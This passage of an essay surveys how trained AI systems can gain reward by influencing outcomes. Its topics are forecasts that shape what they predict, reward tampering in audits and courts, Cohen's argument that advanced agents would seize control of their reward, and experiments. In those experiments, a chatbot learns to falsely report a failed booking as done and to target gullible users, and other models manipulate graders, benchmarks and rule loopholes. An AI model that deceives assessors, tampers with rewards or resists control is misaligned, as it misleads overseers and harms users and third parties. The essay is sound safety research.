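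This lie might be welcome because it halves the risk of default, but the same incentive can also raise that risk. Suppose the company is weaker and q = 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest report is now 0.6 and the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the best report is 1. The forecaster reports that default is certain, which raises its probability from 60% to 80%. The expected penalty is 0.20, as in the first case, because it depends only on how predictable the outcome is, and a company with an 80% chance of default is as predictable as one with an 80% chance of survival.

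The log score's infinite penalty for being certain and wrong rules out a report of 0, but it doesn't make an honest report the best-scoring one. In the first example, the best report under the log score is about 0.18, when the actual chance is about 0.29.

### Bounds on the error

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how general this problem is. They assume that the forecaster knows how the report will affect the outcome, but the person who chooses the scoring rule does not. They call a report a fixed point if it is still accurate after publication, as 0.4 was above, and they count a report as honest if it is a fixed point.

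They show that no proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. Even if a rule makes honesty the unique best policy when forecasts have no influence, for any honest report that rules out no outcome, the world could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a different report score better. This is true even when the response is weak enough that only one honest report exists.

These cases are common, as the slope of the expected Brier penalty at the honest report shows. If the actual chance moves by s for each unit of change in the forecast, the slope at an honest report q is s(1 − 2q). This is zero only if the forecast has no influence (s = 0) or q is exactly one half. Otherwise, the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by shifting the report slightly in one direction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a broader result for smooth scoring rules. If the function relating the forecast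 to the actual chance is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest report short of certainty is the best one is zero.

The size of the error depends on how strong the influence is. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the actual chance is at most s × |p − ½|, so it is never more than s/2. In the default example s is 0.5, so the gap could be up to 25 percentage points, and it is 20. If s were 0.2 and the honest report were still 0.4, the best report would be about 0.37 and the actual chance about 0.39. Few users of a credit forecast would notice an error of that size.

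Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities, each a list of five numbers, was 0.10. The setting is artificial, and nobody has measured in these terms how strongly rating committees or courts respond to forecasts, so the simulations only show that sizeable errors can arise without a contrived response.

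A different scoring rule can shrink the error if there are only two outcomes and someone can put a limit on the forecaster's influence. The forecaster weighs the gain from a more predictable outcome against the penalty for misstating its probability. A rule can make the penalty outweigh the gain at every probability, but only if the stakes grow exponentially across the range. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for the same accuracy near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight guarantee has this defect, and note that an AI model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

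When there are three or more possible outcomes and all that is known about the forecaster's influence is a limit on its size, no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain level. For weak influence, that level is roughly proportional to the influence. So a scoring rule could in principle keep a forecaster of guilty-or-not-guilty verdicts nearly honest, but no proper scoring rule could do the same for a forecaster of whether an agency will raise, keep or lower a rating.

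An honest forecaster may also have several accurate forecasts to choose from, and the choice can affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Their expected penalties under the Brier score are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The score therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which the bank would probably survive, to the 90% forecast, which would probably destroy it.

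### Whether training gives credit for influence

Repeated retraining does not reward influence, and if it converges, it converges to a fixed point. In the bank-run example, retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%. The starting point determines what happens to the bank, but nothing in the training selects for either result.

Whether reinforcement learning gives credit for influence depends on how the developer compares attempts. *Future-as-Label* scored four attempts at each question against the same outcome. Suppose a developer used that method on live questions, published one attempt chosen at random and scored all four on the outcome. The published attempt might change the outcome, but all four would be scored against the same changed outcome, so comparing them would give no credit for causing it. Now suppose the developer kept the same scoring rule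 but published each attempt to a different group of lenders, about a different but similar company, and scored it on what happened to that company. An attempt that made its own outcome more predictable would then beat the others, and training would strengthen whatever produced it.

### Diagrams of what a system can influence

A system that drafts a company's accounts and answers its auditor's questions can affect the outcome in many ways besides forecasting it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to work out which such effects could raise a system's reward. In these diagrams, squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that the item it starts from can affect the item it points to. A dotted arrow into a decision comes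 from something the system can observe when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. If a causal influence diagram of the system is correct, anything worth influencing must therefore lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives an exact condition for systems that make a single decision. Once observations that can't help the decision are removed from the diagram, some choice of probabilities would make an item worth influencing if and only if there is a path from the item to the reward.

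Sometimes a variable affects the reward only through the system's own later decisions. The system can then gain by making the variable more informative, but has no other reason to change it. In the 2019 paper's example of a fitness tracker, better firmware and a more accurate step count help the system choose its advice, whereas the system has reason to change the user's physical activity directly. An auditor's early list of queries could work like the step count. If the list affects the opinion only by helping the system identify errors to correct, the system has an incentive for the list to be clear and complete.

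A diagram has to show what actually causes what. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives. Statistics from past audits therefore can't show on their own which incentives a system has. Someone also has to know, for instance, whether auditors read the system's memos or merely receive them.

### Three kinds of reward tampering

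Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward a developer intends from the reward the system receives. The developer assumes that the two will match under certain conditions, such as nobody editing the scoring program, and that those conditions will hold. A system tampers when its influence breaks those conditions.

Reward function tampering means changing the procedure that turns information into reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the value of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

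Feedback tampering is a special case in which the agent influences the people or data that set the reward function. Avoiding the user in the grid world would be an example. Here the term also covers influencing someone who scores the system directly, such as an auditor.

In input tampering, the agent leaves the procedure unchanged but feeds it false information. In another version of the grid world, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can add fake ones to that view. A self-driving car would be doing the same thing if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

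Tampering also goes by other names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats it as a form of "reward hacking", and warns that a system with a person in its reward loop may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Many authors call some or all kinds of tampering "wireheading", after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word only for interference with the channel through which reward is observed.

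Everitt and colleagues don't count it as tampering when a system exploits a badly designed reward without interfering with it. Suppose an accounting system finds a legal way to move debts into a partnership that the accounting standard leaves off the balance sheet. The auditor sees every document, applies the standard correctly and approves the accounts, so the system has gamed the standard without tampering with the audit.

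### A system rewarded by an audit opinion

Consider a system that keeps a company's books through the year, drafts its accounts and deals with its auditor. It receives a reward of 1 if the auditor issues a clean opinion, a judgment that the accounts are fairly presented in all important respects, and 0 otherwise.

The diagram starts with a square for what the system does and ends with a diamond for the reward. The circles between them represent, in order, the accounts, the records the auditor examines, the auditor's judgement and the opinion. An arrow leads from each shape to the next. The developer expects the system to prepare accurate accounts, the records to support them, and the satisfied auditor to issue a clean opinion, which earns the reward.

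The system's decision also has three arrows that skip part of the chain. They lead to the records, the auditor's judgement, and a separate circle for the accounting standard, which has its own arrow to the opinion.

| Route to a clean opinion | Kind of influence | When it can raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the accounts | Intended task | The auditor would have objected to the errors |
| Supply misleading records | Input tampering | The auditor relies on those records and lacks another source |
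| Persuade the auditor | Feedback tampering | The auditor reads the system's messages and has room for judgement |
| Lobby for a looser standard | Reward function tampering | The change takes effect before a rewarded opinion |

If the accounts are sound and the auditor would have approved them anyway, the system gains nothing from the last three routes. They become useful when the accounts contain a problem that is expensive or impossible to fix, which is the kind of problem the audit exists to catch. A system could therefore behave well in nearly every audit and still have a strong incentive to tamper in the few where such a problem exists.

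The incentive also depends on the risk of being caught. Suppose a clean opinion is worth 1 to the system, and disclosing a doubtful invoice leaves a 60% chance of getting one, while hiding it leaves a 90% chance. The system gains by hiding the invoice if the expected penalty for discovery is below 0.3. With a penalty of 2, the chance of discovery would have to be under 15%.

Persuasion is harder to penalise because much of it is part of the job. An auditor has to estimate things like how many customers will fail to pay, and expects the company to argue for its figures. A memo that explains a good estimate well and a memo that makes a bad estimate sound good both influence the auditor through the same causal path. Which memo is rewarded more depends on how well the auditor can tell them apart.

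Lobbying is slow, so a system rewarded only for this year's audit opinion would gain no reward from lobbying for a standard that takes three years to adopt. The incentive also depends on the scale of deployment. A looser standard helps every company, so a system scored on one company's audit gets only a small share of the benefit. A single model that keeps the books for ten thousand companies, and learns from all their audits, would gain from every opinion that the new standard made easier to obtain.

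Rewarding the system for predicting the opinion correctly, rather than for getting a clean opinion, changes its incentives again. A system that has forecast a bad opinion could then gain by leaving the records in a mess. As with the default forecasts, the system can gain by making the outcome more predictable, whether that outcome is good or bad.

The labels in the table depend on what one counts as part of the reward function. Lobbying changes the function if it includes the auditor and the standard, but not if it is only the line of code that converts a clean opinion into a 1, because everything the auditor does is then outside it. A commenter on a later essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, raised a similar puzzle about a model that was told to make a program fast and instead overwrote the timer. Another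 commenter classed the timer as an input, like a camera, but agreed that there are edge cases. The arrows are more useful than the labels because they show what someone would have to block.

### When the decision creates the fact

The audit diagram contains a circle for the accounts, so it is fairly clear that tampering with the records means the opinion no longer depends on the accounts in the way the developer assumed.

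If a system's task is to help defend people in court, the relevant outcome is their legal status, which the verdict itself settles. Tampering therefore can't be recognised by comparing the verdict with a separate fact about whether the defendant is legally acquitted. The system is meant to persuade the judge, but bribing the judge produces the same status and the same reward, at least until another court sets the verdict aside.

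Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tampering depends on the conditions that the user assumes and on which part of the world counts as the reward function. A record of states, actions and rewards doesn't contain that information, so nobody can identify tampering from the record alone. In the grid world, the designers decide that the agent should not step on certain tiles. Courts similarly use rules, such as those against private contact with the judge or paying witnesses, to distinguish persuading the court from corrupting it.

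When an institution defines the ground truth, there is no independent fact against which to check for tampering, so developers have to rely largely on procedural rules. These rules are less help when a system does something permitted on a scale that the people who wrote them did not anticipate. Suppose an accounting body invites comments on a proposed standard and a system drafts thousands of them, each accurate and each submitted by a real company that agrees with it. The body then loosens the standard. Accounts that would have failed last year now comply, so an auditor is correct to approve them, and later checks against the standard will confirm the approval. The developer can call this tampering only if it decided in advance that the system should not influence the standard, or at least not by that means.

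An AI system has to be allowed some influence, or it could do nothing. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about inputs. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but nobody objects because the change is within the range the designer expected. For an audit or a trial, people would have to agree on the range of acceptable influence, and companies, auditors and investors might each set it differently.

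### The argument that capable systems would tamper

A path in a diagram shows that a system might gain by tampering, but the system may never discover the path or act on it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced systems would discover such a path and act on it. Their argument starts from an ambiguity in what a reward means. A developer sends a reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, and the system has to work out what it is. One hypothesis is that sending the reward is itself what satisfies the developer. No observation can refute this hypothesis, because every reward the system has received is consistent with it.

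Cohen and Hutter described the choice in an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). In their example, an operator in Oxford types rewards at a keyboard. Under one model of the world, reward is whatever comes from the keyboard, and the agent's best plan is to take over the keyboard. Under a more benign model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. An agent that gives some weight to both models can benefit from an experiment to find out which one to plan by.

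The bookkeeping system would face the same ambiguity. Its past rewards fit "keep accurate accounts", "get the auditor's signature" and "get a 1 into the log". It could separate the first two by leaving in an error that the auditor is likely to miss. If it still receives the reward, the reward depends on the signature rather than on accuracy. Part of the ambiguity goes away when the decision creates the fact. For a system asked to win an acquittal, the verdict is the correct goal, although the system could still aim to get a 1 into the log instead.

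In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen sets out and defends the six assumptions behind the conclusion. In simplified form:

1. The system generates hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal is the goal.
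4. It can test that hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. Some way to intervene in the reward exists. Cohen holds that this is likely for a system with a wide range of actions unless a theoretical argument rules it out.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that such a system, if it planned over a long period, would take control of anything that might interrupt its reward, and that everyone would die as a result. Tampering with an audit requires much less, because the system would only have to get past one auditor. The sixth assumption matters here only to the extent that the auditor resists.

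The essay also describes where the assumptions might fail. A system that has seen only chess boards may well have a strong bias toward "reward comes from winning", because a world model containing only chess is simpler than one that also contains the computer running the game. This exception doesn't help much with a system that corresponds with auditors and has to model them to do its job. The fourth assumption is weaker if the system plans only a short way ahead, since an experiment then takes up a larger share of its planning horizon. The fifth may fail if the developer physically isolates the system together with its operator, but this is impractical for a company's bookkeeping.

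Cohen estimates the probabilities of these failures, deliberately leaning toward optimism. For example, Cohen estimates a 30% chance that the fourth assumption fails for at least 30% of very advanced systems whose builders take no precautions against this problem. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the argument is about an idealised agent that chooses its actions to obtain reward. Whether training produces anything like that agent is a separate dispute.

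### Does training on reward produce a system that seeks it?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a model with reward generally does not make it seek reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which are reinforcement learning algorithms that directly adjust a model to make rewarded actions more likely. These methods use reward to update the model after it has acted, and nothing requires the model to represent reward or have it as a goal.

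In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the computations active at the time, which mostly concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button changes its future behaviour, it could press the button itself, but its training has given it no motive to, since thoughts about the button never led to a reward. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons.

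Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that they apply only if the learner tries everything often enough to discover every source of reward. A real system would destroy itself long before then. Selecting for reward also doesn't guarantee a system that seeks reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people pursue food, friends and children without caring about genetic fitness as such.

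Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a system that picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that simply tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Limited exploration protects the motive to complete the task only if reward and task completion coincide almost perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, suggested this might happen if a system that already cares about the task, and understands its situation, deliberately avoids experiences that could change its mind. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible when small mismatches are everywhere. If human raters score a system's answers, the system can almost always do slightly better by considering what the raters will like.

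Audits and court cases look more like Finnveden's raters than Turner's button. An auditor's opinion of the accounts differs from their actual accuracy in many small ways, because auditors get tired, trust some clients more than others and prefer tidy files. A system trained on these opinions would encounter such mismatches constantly, but it might learn from them to please auditors rather than to seek reward in Turner's sense. A system with that goal would have no reason to edit the log.

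Cohen's essay answers Turner differently. It describes an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent must work out from its first attempts what earns reward and why, then do more of it, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that has learned this strategy could apply it elsewhere. The argument is strongest for systems that see their rewards as they work. The forecaster in *Future-as-Label* never saw a score while forecasting, so it had no opportunity to use the strategy. A model might still learn from its training material how developers score such systems, though.

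Turner now considers direct reward seeking more likely than in 2022, because a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen them. In the follow-up essay, Turner still maintains that recent language models mostly find unintended ways to complete tasks and rarely pursue the reward signal, a question that researchers have now studied experimentally. Turner also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

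### Tampering that training happens to reward

The dispute may matter less to institutions than it seems, because a system can learn to tamper without seeking reward. On Turner's own account, training strengthens whatever led to reward, so if tampering led to reward, training strengthens tampering. Turner accepts this for a robot that bumps into the button while exploring early in training, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. An institution can't take the same precaution with an auditor when the system's job is to deal with that auditor.

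Suppose the bookkeeping system sends each auditor a covering memo, and one memo in ten happens to include a sentence falsely suggesting that a difficult estimate has already been thoroughly checked. Auditors who read the sentence ask fewer questions, and the rate of clean opinions rises from 80% to 85%. Memos with the sentence earn an average reward of 0.85 and the others 0.80, so training will tend to make the sentence more common. This can happen even if the system has no theory of auditors and no concept of reward. The developer may not notice, since the figures show only that the company's audits are going better.

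This process works only if the system occasionally produces the sentence to begin with, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen. The effect must also be distinguishable from chance. With these numbers, the difference between the two kinds of memo becomes twice its standard error after about 2,300 audits. A system working for a single company, at one audit a year, would never reach that number, but a model that handled several thousand companies could reach it in one season.

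Learning of this kind stops when training stops. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents with a training cut-off from continual learners, which keep adjusting to feedback as they act. If the developer freezes the bookkeeping model before releasing it, a sentence that sways real auditors gets no further reinforcement, although the model keeps any habits it learned in training. This protection ends if the developer trains the next version on this year's memos and opinions.

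A learned habit and a deliberate search for reward would lead to different behaviour when conditions change. If auditors stopped reading covering memos, a system with only the habit would keep including the sentence for a while, to no effect. A system seeking clean opinions by any available means would try something else, perhaps in the records. A system seeking the reward itself might bypass the audit and target the log. A developer could test this in a simulation by closing one route at a time and observing what the system tries next.

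## Experiments with learning systems

In a simulation, researchers can control what a learner is able to influence and check whether it learns to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated learners that could make their own future data easier to predict. It found that a learner may do this under one training method but not under another, even though the scoring stays the same.

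### Selecting among learners

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call it "hidden" if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had.

In the simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers average zero and the penalty is squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and removes the first number's variance from the expected penalty at the next step. This lowers the total expected penalty whenever that variance is more than 0.25.

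Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make their later data easier, since each update used only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 gets easier data, scores well and is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

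A second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so cooperating means giving up reward now to improve later conditions. The agents are supposed to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should always defect. Agents given ordinary training did defect, but those trained with the outer loop often cooperated.

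Q-learning, another algorithm, sometimes failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards the agent received after taking it. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperation happens in rounds that follow cooperation. Those rounds give higher rewards, so the agent overestimates the value of cooperating.

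Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A small neural network chose which type of article to show first and was scored on how well it predicted clicks. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less, so some drift was built in. The experiment tested whether the outer loop would add to it. With 20 recommenders and an outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When runs were compared at equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra drift only above about 60%. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity to influence users' interests.

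The researchers tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each one moved on before it could benefit from changes it had made. This mostly worked in the two simple tests and failed on the news site.

An outer loop can be a human decision rather than a piece of software. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a bookkeeping model and keeps the one whose clients received the largest number of clean audit opinions. That choice would favour a version whose memos happened to make auditors less careful, even if the company had trained every version only to reproduce past accounts.

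### Trading on a price the agent can move

Financial benchmarks are published figures, such as average prices or interest rates, that determine payments under some contracts. A trader who holds such a contract may gain by moving the benchmark, even if the trades that move it lose money.

Suppose 100 shares change hands during a session, and a trader has a contract that pays the average price on 1,000 shares. The trader buys 20 of the 100 shares for $5 more than each is worth, which loses $100. The average price rises by 20 × 5/100 = $1, so the contract pays $1,000 more. If nobody else changes their prices, overpaying is profitable whenever the contract covers more shares than the market trades. The size of the overpayment doesn't affect that condition, because it scales the loss and the gain equally.

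Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark β was the volume-weighted average price of all trades, and the manipulator's payoff was:

total payoff = trading surplus + ψβ

Here ψ is the manipulator's outside holding in the benchmark, either 40 or −40 units. The manipulator could hold at most ten shares in the market itself.

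This manipulator followed a fixed rule rather than learning. It shifted an ordinary offer up or down by a set amount, whichever way helped its outside holding. The researchers gave it five sizes of shift to choose from, including zero, and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by changing only its own strategy. The share's long-run average value was 100,000, and every market they tried had an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its offers by 2,500. It lost money on its trades but gained more than that from the benchmark.

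The manipulator traded with the ordinary traders at prices that favored them, so they gained too and had no reason to avoid it. The losses fell on people outside the market who held the other side of the benchmark contracts. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) also tested manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same pattern of gains and losses. These manipulators were still given outside holdings tied to the benchmark, so they had to learn only how to manipulate it, not that doing so would benefit them.

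Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo tested an agent with no outside contract in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026). The agent traded one asset over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could make an expected profit only through its own effect on the price. Its inputs were the step number, its holdings and the price, and it had no model of how trades affect prices.

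The simulated market could be manipulated because a trade of size v permanently moved the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1. An order 20 times as large moved the price only about 1.35 times as far, so a trader could buy in many small pieces, raising the price each time, and then sell everything at once near the top. Trading costs, which grew with the square of the order size, limited the profit.

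After 500 training episodes, the agent had learned to buy over the first 20 steps and sell at the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that used the correct form of the market model but estimated its three parameters from simulated trades. The table gives average profits in the tests that followed.

| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 episodes | Model-based method, 500 samples | Model-based method, 5,000 samples |
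|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At the middle level of volatility, the agent did better than a method that had the right model and ten times as much data. At the lowest level, the model-based method did better because its larger sample gave accurate enough estimates. The agent's profits were statistically significant at both of these levels but not at the highest, where even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made no statistically significant profit. The researchers estimated the highest level from Microsoft's share price, so the agent succeeded only in markets much calmer than the real one.

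The agent also had less to discover than the paper's title suggests, because its reward at each step was the price times the amount bought, minus a cost, which favoured buying straight away. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in this model. The requirement to finish with no holdings forced the closing trade. The agent still had to learn how much to trade at each step, and it moved from large, erratic orders to smaller, steady ones.

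*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) ties a model more closely to a real market. It studies spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing a large order that one intends to cancel. On Nasdaq in April 2023, orders for the immediate sale of Apple shares arrived about ten times as often when the waiting orders were mostly to sell as when they were mostly to buy. A large false sell order can therefore attract real sellers, which helps someone who wants to buy.

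In a model by Cartea and colleagues, an algorithm places orders for a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell. None of the algorithm's available actions is labelled as spoofing. They worked out the conditions under which the most profitable sequence is a large order on one side followed by an order on the other. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, these conditions held for some range of the market maker's aversion to holding stock. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy of the kind they consider, but they did not run one in a live market.

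### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot scored by its users can raise its score by influencing their judgement, which is a form of feedback tampering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, the updated chatbot held the next set of conversations. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and safety training had already made it behave well in nearly all of these situations.

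In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other settings, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for harmful behaviour, to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and to agree with extreme political opinions.

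Williams and colleagues then made only some users easy to manipulate. In simulated therapy conversations, these users' background notes contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no substantial change.

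This result matters for institutions because assessors also differ. A model that writes to hundreds of auditors could learn to behave well with nearly all of them and mislead the few who accept weak evidence. An average over all its audits would barely reveal this difference in behavior.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. However, the simulated users followed prompts that made them manipulable, and the background notes gave the chatbot unusually clear clues. The researchers describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic and argue only that a minority of real users might give similar feedback. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead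 models to mislead the annotators who check their factual answers and code.

An assessor can also be a language model. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested four AI judges by adding persuasive wording to solutions to maths problems, and all four were vulnerable to it. The mathematics stayed the same, so a higher mark did not reflect a better solution. The researchers wrote the persuasive wording themselves, so the experiment does not show whether a model in training would discover this weakness.

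*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade an 8-billion-parameter one. The trained model became significantly more persuasive, including toward two models from other developers that were not used in its training, but it remained less persuasive than frontier models.

### SocioHack: 72 simulated rule systems

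A system can also raise its score without influencing an assessor, by finding things that the rules allow but their writers did not intend. Liu, Mou and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 had planted loopholes in made-up institutions. The last 20 moved those same loopholes to fantasy worlds, to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read about real institutions.

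Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, separately on each rule system. Its prompt described the rules, its role and the scoring, and told it to aim for a high score. The prompt did not ask it to look for loopholes. Training lasted ten rounds, each of which worked as follows:

1. The model wrote six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, acted as the simulator. It matched each plan to actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences from written instructions and calculated a score. The model in training saw neither the list nor the instructions.
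3. A plan that broke a current rule received no reward. Any other plan received between 0 and 1 for its rank within the group, plus 1 if it beat the best score so far or 0.5 if it didn't.
4. Training made plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. When a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, Gemini-3-flash wrote a patch to close it. The patch became one of the rules in the next round.

The researchers used the amendments they had removed as an answer key. Recall is the share of amendments that matched at least one of the model's strategies, and precision is the share of strategies that matched an amendment. On the historical rules, the trained model reached 61.25% recall and 90.85% precision.

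The researchers compared this with three methods that were also allowed 60 plans but did not train the model. The first generated all 60 independently, the second repeatedly prompted the model with a growing list of patches, and the third used an evolutionary search that combined and altered high-scoring plans.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Made-up institutions, recall | Fantasy worlds, recall |
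|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent plans | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The untrained model could already find more than half of the historical loopholes, so training improved on the best alternative by only 7.5 percentage points. In the made-up institutions, training did about as well as evolutionary search, and in the fantasy worlds it did worse than simply generating 60 plans. Memory might explain part of this pattern, since the model may have read public accounts of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues instead argue that planted loopholes are concentrated in one place and easy to exhaust, whereas real regulations leave more to find after the first patches.

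A transfer test supports the idea that training taught a general skill. When the researchers trained a model only on the historical rules, its best saved version beat direct training by more than 15 points on both other sets. They also repeated the historical experiment with four smaller open-weight models, which reached 46–52% recall.

One of the historical systems covers airline tickets. The model earned a point for each dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the destination. It proposed booking a cheaper flight with a layover at the real destination and leaving the airport there. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop, and leaving frequent flyer numbers off the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. This shows how thoroughly a plan can work around a set of rules, but also that one broad plan can account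 for most of a system's recall.

Liu and colleagues also used Gemini-3-flash to judge which strategies matched which amendments, and they checked its labels against human ones. Two annotators independently labelled 100 pairs and agreed on 83, and a third settled the rest. Gemini's labels matched the final human labels on 93 pairs. Some of its mistakes favoured the trained model, such as counting a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes as exploiting a loophole about those boxes.

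In a separate check of the simulator, two annotators reviewed each of 64 plans. They judged the recorded actions a reasonable reading of the plan in 89.8% of reviews. Both annotators accepted the reading for 81% of plans, or 74% excluding plans for which the simulator recorded no actions.

A model might also score well by exploiting quirks of the simulator instead of gaps in the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the model 441 pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance. This is some evidence that the model wasn't exploiting the simulator, but not decisive evidence, because a model could learn a habit that raises its scores without being able to predict them.

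Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the model's first loophole but left recall mostly unchanged. The most effective of several changes to training reduced average recall from 70% to 57% on three of the rule systems. When the researchers asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. In longer runs of 100 rounds on five systems, loopholes kept accumulating, and later plans often reused the same trick while following the wording of the patches more closely.

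SocioHack tests whether a model exploits rules, and it has no officials for the model to persuade. Most of what the model did would therefore not count as reward tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it did not interfere with the scoring process. The rules did change in response to the model's behaviour, but they only became stricter. A real company could also argue against a stricter rule or ask for an exemption.

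### Resistance, detection and cost

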